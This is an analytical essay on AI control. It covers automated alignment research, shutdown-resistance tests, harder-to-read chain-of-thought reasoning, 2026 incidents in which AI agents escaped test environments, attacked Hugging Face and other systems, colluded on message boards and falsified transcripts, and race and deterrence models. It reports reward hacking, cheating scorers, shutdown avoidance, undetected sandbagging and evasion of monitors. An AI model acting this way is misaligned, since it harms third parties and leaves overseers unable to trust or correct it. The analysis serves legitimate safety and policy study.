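A trusted model could also help by inventing better ways to train the next one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. The Claude copies recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

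Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the automated researchers' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, within the noise. Some copies had also cheated. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and instructed the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.

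A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and privacy violations. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tested them and built on whatever scored well. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the Claude copies closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The methods also helped on tests the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

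The study compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours and together submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best Claude method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look especially large because it shows 85% for Claude and 20% for people, but the figure for people is the average of their proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

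In the part of the study most relevant to superintelligence, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment training, and the test was the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet had been trying to improve on. The study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a stronger claim than its current title.

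### Extending control or delegating it

In the August study, people chose the failures and the tests, and Claude looked for methods that did well on the tests. This extended human control, because people got more done towards goals they had set and could check. If Claude also chose the tests and decided whether the results were good enough, people would be delegating much of their control.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding the work and exercising control over it. By that definition, an energy minister who signs a safety report she can't understand isn't exercising oversight, even if the report is accurate.

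In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI developers to delegate more to their systems as those systems improve. At first, people would set the direction and judge what the results mean. Later, AI agents would invent the measures and write the safety assessments, while the human researchers would act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is plotting anything.

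Some research questions have no clear test. Nobody can directly check, for example, whether good behaviour in experiments means a much more capable system will behave well in the world. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will often be ones people miss. They may also be errors no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model taking it.

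Test results are also hard to combine, because the tests may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if copies of one model designed all ten and share a blind spot, the chance could be close to one in ten. The August study had a mild version of this problem, since Opus 4.8 did the research and also checked it for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

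Human researchers also make mistakes and share biases, so the problem would remain if people did all the work themselves. Chen and colleagues avoided much of it by choosing failures that existing tests could measure. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the questions people most need help with. Delegation of this kind is still mostly a plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

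### Models that kept going

Overseers who spot a problem still need to be able to stop the system. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some leading models learned that a shutdown was coming, avoided it and kept working. The researchers concluded that such resistance may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that we can infer much from this about whether future systems would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. He reads most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance, and sees little sign of resistance when both the request to stop and the reasons for it are clear.

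A model may keep working after a shutdown notice because it finds the notice ambiguous and gives its task priority, and clearer instructions or better training might fix that. It would be more worrying if the model had learned to protect itself, because a more capable model would be better at it. The two explanations are compatible, and the tests are weak evidence for the second. But an operator needs the off switch to work even when the instructions are badly worded, so a failure to comply matters whatever the cause.

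### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use other AI models to search this "chain of thought" for early signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

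OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which people pushed the model to hide. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop might reflect weaker monitoring, if the flags depended partly on reasoning that Astra no longer writes down. The two findings are therefore hard to weigh separately.

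Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking internally. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. Anthropic also relies on readable reasoning. It is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in its August study, because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to show up in the model's reasoning.

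### From these gaps to superintelligence

Applying these results to superintelligence requires assuming that the first overseer in the chain is trustworthy and that every later gap is small, as Bowkis and colleagues make explicit. Recursive self-improvement could violate the second condition, because a company in a race has reasons to skip stages. Even small stages don't always help. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, they improved results a lot on chess, slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences.

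The trends would also have to continue far beyond any system that researchers have tested. They might not, because in Engels and colleagues' model a player can show no skill at a game until it passes some threshold and then improve quickly. A form of deception that only a superintelligence could manage would not appear in experiments on weaker models. Overseers would also need some substitute for the known answers that make these experiments possible. They have one for some tasks, such as a formal proof that a simple program can check or a power grid that visibly works, but not for judging a system's intentions.

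Finally, each stage would have to be extremely reliable. If superintelligence is 20 stages away and people want the total risk of failure to stay below 1%, each stage can fail at most about once in 2,000 times. To show that with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 6,000 consecutive successful trials at each stage, against systems trying as hard to win as the real system might. Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models, and the Guards lost many of them.

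## What the incidents of 2026 say

The overseers in those experiments knew they were in a contest. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were in one for more than a week without realising it. AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many other incidents came to light over the following months. All the systems involved were much weaker than a superintelligence, so the incidents show how well developers control the AI they already have.

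### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. It had left off some of the safeguards it gives customers to see what the agents could do at full strength. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group.

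OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

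OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, during training. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

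Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert about its systems, and told the public on 21 July.

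METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, kept its own response out of scope, and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

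OpenAI is the main source on its own response. California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, that it overlooked earlier warnings and did not detect the attack itself. OpenAI rejects the suit, but its own chronology largely supports both allegations.

### Who noticed, and how soon

Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between July and September, which Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises. In each, a model reached real systems during a cybersecurity test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the systems of a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised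 unrelated accounts before stopping, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents reached outside systems that summer. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The table covers the cases with a clearer public record.

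| Incident | Who noticed, and how soon | Who could stop it | When the public heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | A training pause, stricter isolation and wider monitoring |
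| OpenAI agents use a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages in June | OpenAI. The moderators could only delete pages, and an agent posted a workaround | September, after outside researchers investigated | California cites the case in its lawsuit |
| OpenAI agents reach an Australian Medicare portal, June | Within about three months | OpenAI | September | California cites Australian government sites in its lawsuit |
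| An OpenAI model spends cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, 26 June | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI | October | OpenAI extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and test runs |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic knew by late July | Anthropic, though one model backed off by itself | 30 July | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, 20 September | OpenAI, at about the same time | OpenAI, which stopped the run | By 25 September | An 11-day pause and no internet access in frontier training |
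| An OpenAI agent writes scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, autumn | OpenAI, within weeks | The agent never ran them | 18 November | OpenAI suspects a side effect of safety training but is unsure |

The wiki case is unusual because outsiders understood it before OpenAI said anything. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which were sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

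OpenAI seems to be noticing incidents sooner. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had listed 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October, and that most dated from May or June but took months to find or disclose. The latest was on 6 October, when an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. Some of this improvement may not be real, because an October incident that took as long to discover as the cryptocurrency payment did would stay unknown until January. But OpenAI now monitors many more of its runs, so some of the improvement probably is real.

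It is also hard to tell how common such incidents are. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. These counts rise when people pay more attention, and none includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute did report its total number of runs, and agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122, or about 8%. One agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

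### Which kinds of control held

The incidents tested some of Aguirre's five properties (comprehension, modifiable goals, boundaries, override and shutdown) much harder than others.

Developers' boundaries failed in nearly every incident because such a failure is what made a case count as an incident. The incidents show that boundaries can fail, but the Institute's 8% is a better guide to how often they do.

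Shutdown worked, though slowly. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. Stopping agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from earlier agents and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. An energy minister who switched off her grid controller would likewise have to find every copy of it and every change it had made.

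Nobody tested override during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to override, so we don't know whether the agents would have obeyed a clear order to leave Hugging Face alone. The closest thing to a test was on the wiki, where the agents carried on after moderators intervened. But those moderators were strangers to the agents, and they deleted pages rather than giving orders.

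People failed to understand the incidents as they happened but understood them much better afterwards. The agents had written down their reasoning, including doubts about whether they had permission, and investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but on 27 June the responders had the alert, the test and the message board in front of them and still misjudged what these meant. The written record was not fully reliable either, and could mislead a human reader. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in the hope of fooling the scorer.

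There is the least evidence about modifying goals. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is too early to say how well this works. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

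### Bad test conditions or early loss of control

OpenAI's technical report calls the July attack an "outlier scenario", caused by an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and misleading messages. Customers never use models in that state. In OpenAI's later tests of the same kind with the ordinary ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, some companies set up tests badly, agents did damage while trying to pass them, and people stopped it.

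Stuart Russell is more pessimistic. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI certainly failed to constrain its agents, and it now calls the incident a "warning shot".

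It is harder to defend the word "outlier" after more than 100 notifications, even if many concern minor matters. The hundredfold reduction is impressive, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and just one set up the main message board that the others joined. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop others from moving private data. This didn't protect Hugging Face, because the remaining agents carried on.

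Developers also cannot simply stop running models without their usual safeguards. They need these tests to find out what a model could do if someone removed or bypassed its safeguards, and a convincing safety case depends on the answer. Better isolation would reduce the risk, but some of the riskiest moments in development will still come from these tests.

OpenAI hadn't lost control in the sense of being unable to stop the system, since its staff could have ended the run on 27 June and decided not to. But they no longer had an accurate picture of what the agents were doing. This is reassuring about present systems, because a company can fix its alerts and its chain of command, but much less reassuring about superintelligence. The July agents crashed a service, set off alarms and wrote out their plans in readable English. A far more capable system that intended to go unnoticed would probably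 do none of these things, so its operators would have no reason to stop it.

### What it took to pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. After the July attack, it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some research continued during the pause, and the company restored a limited way for models to run code "fairly quickly", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

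The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it was suspending the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models after a research model briefly reached the internet through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, the date in a Press Trust of India report. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, probably by mistake.

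OpenAI has resumed training, without access to the internet. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents could not "trivially exploit" any remaining route to the internet while hiding from its monitors. That standard allows routes that are difficult to exploit. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume. METR and Redwood separately reported weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but as of October neither organisation had verified the fixes.

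Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It has released several models since. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that a leading company can stop while its rivals carry on. But they were short and partial, and each came only after an incident. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but has not published a total. It estimates that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is a considerable expense but not a ruinous one for a company of OpenAI's size. We can infer little from the pauses about whether OpenAI would stop for a year, or would stop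 because of an argument that something might go wrong.

OpenAI has also clarified its rules for stopping work. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. A total of an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the attack lasted about two and a half days. For agents that worked 50 times faster, like the staff in Aguirre's example of the slow chief executive, an hour would be like two days. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would solve the speed problem by having a machine make the decision.

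Pausing was relatively easy because nobody outside OpenAI depended on an unfinished model. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes a harder case. Several American banks have responded to the incidents by limiting their own agents' working time and access. They are also preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A bank without a backup could still shut its agents down, but it might wait much too long to do it.

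### How much of the research Claude leads

Developers are meanwhile handing more of the work of building AI to AI systems. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August.

This is a rare attempt to measure delegation, and the rise is very fast. But the measurement relies partly on Claude models' own ratings of how much they contributed, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the models tend to overrate their contribution, the true figure is lower. No outside organisation has published a comparable measurement.

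A share can also grow without people giving anything up. Suppose people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then takes on 34 small projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for, its share rises from 1% to 26%, and people still lead 99. If Claude instead took over 25 of the people's projects, its share would also be 26%, but people would have given up about a quarter of their projects. Anthropic's figure alone does not distinguish between these cases.

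It also does not show how good the supervision is. OpenAI's agents were under human supervision on 27 June, when the people responsible saw the message board and let the run continue. To judge whether Anthropic still controls the research Claude leads, we would need to know how often its staff reject or reverse Claude's decisions, and how often they later wish they had.

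## What race models and scenarios say about seeking control first

A company that hands its research over to AI slowly may fall behind one that does it quickly, and with superintelligence it might never catch up. According to a common argument, whoever first controls a superintelligent system will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a responsible company or government must do so before an irresponsible one. That conclusion follows only if several claims are true, including that a developer in a hurry will still be able to control what it has built.

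### The case for being first

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to overpower everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or ending civilisation.

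In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for seeking dominance. He thinks that once AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. He concludes that the United States and its allies should win the race, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

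In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this reasoning but think it will lead states to sabotage one another. They are responding to critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that one country could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

| Premise | Who accepts it | Who rejects or doubts it |
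|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement can turn a short lead into a huge one | Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Hendrycks and Khoja | Wildeford and Delaney, and the replacement doctrine's supporters, who expect slower progress |
| A huge lead in AI brings military dominance | Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Khoja | The replacement doctrine's supporters |
| The winner can control its system | Aschenbrenner and other supporters of the dominance doctrine | Aguirre and supporters of the extinction doctrine |
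| Rivals will not stop the leader in time | Anyone who recommends racing to win | Hendrycks and Khoja |
| The winner will use its power better than its rivals would | Each contender, about itself | Its rivals |

The last premise is the hardest to settle by argument, because a government's promise to use its power well means little to the governments it could crush. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions. Amadori and colleagues note that the winning country might also become unstable at home. Its president, its generals and the company that built the system could all claim the right to give the orders.

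### Two developers in a race

A developer who accepts every premise in the table still has to consider how rushing affects its chances of keeping control. Suppose Ada and Ben each run a company that could build a superintelligence. Ada values controlling it herself at 100, and both value a system that nobody controls at 0. The winner has an 80% chance of keeping control if both are careful, 50% if one rushes, and 30% if both rush. The 50% applies whoever wins, because a careful developer with a fast rival has less time for checks. If only one company rushes, it wins the race 90% of the time. If both rush or both are careful, each is equally likely to win.

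If Ada rushes and Ben doesn't, and she places no value on Ben having control, her expected result is $0.9\times0.5\times100=45$. The table gives her results in the other cases. Ben's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| What they do | Ada's result if Ben's control is worth 0 to her | Ada's result if it is worth 50 to her |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 40 | 60 |
| Ada rushes, Ben is careful | 45 | 47.5 |
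| Ada is careful, Ben rushes | 5 | 27.5 |
| Both rush | 15 | 22.5 |

If Ben's control is worth nothing to Ada, she should rush whatever he does, because she gets 45 instead of 40 if he is careful and 15 instead of 5 if he rushes. Ben reasons the same way, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both rush and get 15 each although they could have had 40 each by being careful. If Ben's control is worth 50 to her, she should be careful whatever he does, because she gets 60 instead of 47.5 if he is careful and 27.5 instead of 22.5 if he rushes. She is no more generous or cautious by nature than before. She would still rather win than lose to Ben, but not enough to accept a higher risk that neither of them ends up in control.

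In the middle of the range, where each values the other's control at between about 14 and 33, each does best by copying the other. At 25, for example, Ada gets 50 if she and Ben are both careful and 46.25 if she rushes while he is careful. But if she expects him to rush, she does slightly better by rushing too. Two such developers could end up in a dangerous race simply because neither trusted the other to be careful, and good inspections might be enough to prevent it.

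Now suppose that rushing nearly always destroys control, with a 5% chance of keeping it if one of them rushes and 1% if both do. Even if Ada places no value on Ben having control, rushing while Ben is careful is worth only 4.5 to her, far less than the 40 she gets if both are careful. If Ben rushes, she gets 0.5 whether or not she rushes too, so she no longer has any reason to rush.

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that this is close to the real situation. Tools give their owners power, but he expects AI to absorb more of that power as it becomes more autonomous. Winning the race would then only determine who released an uncontrollable system. If Aguirre is right, there is neither a selfish nor an unselfish reason to race. But Ben has to believe this too. If he still thinks a rusher keeps control half the time, he will rush, and Ada will be in danger even though she knows better. Evidence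 about whether developers can control superintelligence could therefore affect how fast they go, as well as how well they prepare.

### How much safety a racer gives up

Real developers can cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams, each of which chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Each team also has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ. The team with the highest value of $c-s$ builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

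A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Ada's enmity is 1 if she sees no value in Ben's control, and 0.5 if she values it half as much as her own.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the team gains εse/µ. But it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

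$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and nearly all the advantage comes from taking risks, so the teams take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, a team that drops every precaution can make up half of the largest possible gap in capability. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

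| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and here so does adding teams. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak can only win by taking risks, whereas a team with no information can't tell whether it needs to. If everyone's capability is public, the leader also cuts its safety when the second team is close behind.

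Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own strength. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's strength than if each knows only its own.

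Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Several proposals for national and international AI projects would merge teams. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest steering research towards methods for which skipping precautions saves little time. How much time it saves is an empirical question. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power its monitored models need, which suggests that at least some precautions are practical in a close race.

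The teams in the model can do little except choose how much risk to take. They can't inspect one another and sign an agreement, or attack a rival's data centre. So the finding about information is a warning about publishing progress when teams can respond only by going faster. It doesn't show that inspections would be harmful if governments could use the results to stop a dangerous project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

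States have other options, including sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep any country from seeking dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If American intelligence learned that China was about to let AI systems do all its AI research, the United States might secretly corrupt Chinese training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. China could do the same to the United States. If both know this, neither should expect to finish a bid for dominance, so neither should start one. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to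 be buried easily, and because most AI laboratories have poor security.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state acts. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must survive the attack and it must know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project before the rival has superintelligence, so it doesn't need to survive a superintelligent attack, or even admit responsibility for the sabotage.

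In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz separates the claim that states are already in this position from the claim that they should deliberately make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation, putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. He doubts the first claim, because a government will be deterred only if it believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will attack in time, and can either succeed or turn the attack into total war. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, however, are an example in favour of Hendrycks and Khoja's view. Because governments only sometimes act, a state considering a bid for dominance has some reason to hope that it won't be stopped.

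They also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed so little computing power. Rivals could misread the intentions of a country that is stockpiling chips only for a national cloud service, or miss a breakthrough hidden by a country that seems to be behind.

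Even a good intelligence agency could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 100 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that the agency flags 90% of real bids and 5% of ordinary projects. Among 10,000 projects, it would flag 90 real bids and 495 ordinary ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. A cautious government would want to wait for more evidence, but it might attack if it feared losing everything in the meantime. Its rival could foresee this and attack first. Spying would add to the suspicion, since a spy who can check how far a project has got may also be able to steal it.

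Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and this is why they want inspections. But when rivals prepare to sabotage each other, each has a new reason to hide its most important work, which makes inspections more necessary and harder to arrange.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August, under human supervision, would fall on the permitted side. But satellite images of a data centre wouldn't show whether AI was leading 26% of the research or all of it. David Abecassis, another of their critics, argues that a project could go from the red line to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving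 no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also think that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. A vague line works better for deterring attackers than for guiding an AI company, which improves its systems every week and could cross the line without meaning to.

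Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. The best answer is to threaten only projects that use the riskiest methods. If a country could keep its ordinary AI industry by avoiding fully autonomous research, it would have something to lose by continuing that research. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend this, and add that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down.

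*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that if those defences made projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to agree not to harden their projects too much, which means asking companies to leave their most valuable property open to foreign attack. *Against racing to AGI* also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently.

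Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope it will last until states have a better verification system. Under MAIM, nobody should control superintelligence until then. It seems more useful as a warning about what a race could provoke than as a system to rely on for long.

### Who ends up in command in the scenarios

Simple models give each side a few choices and a number for each result. Scenarios instead follow particular people through a sequence of events, which can reveal decisions the models leave out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government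 officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story follows both choices.

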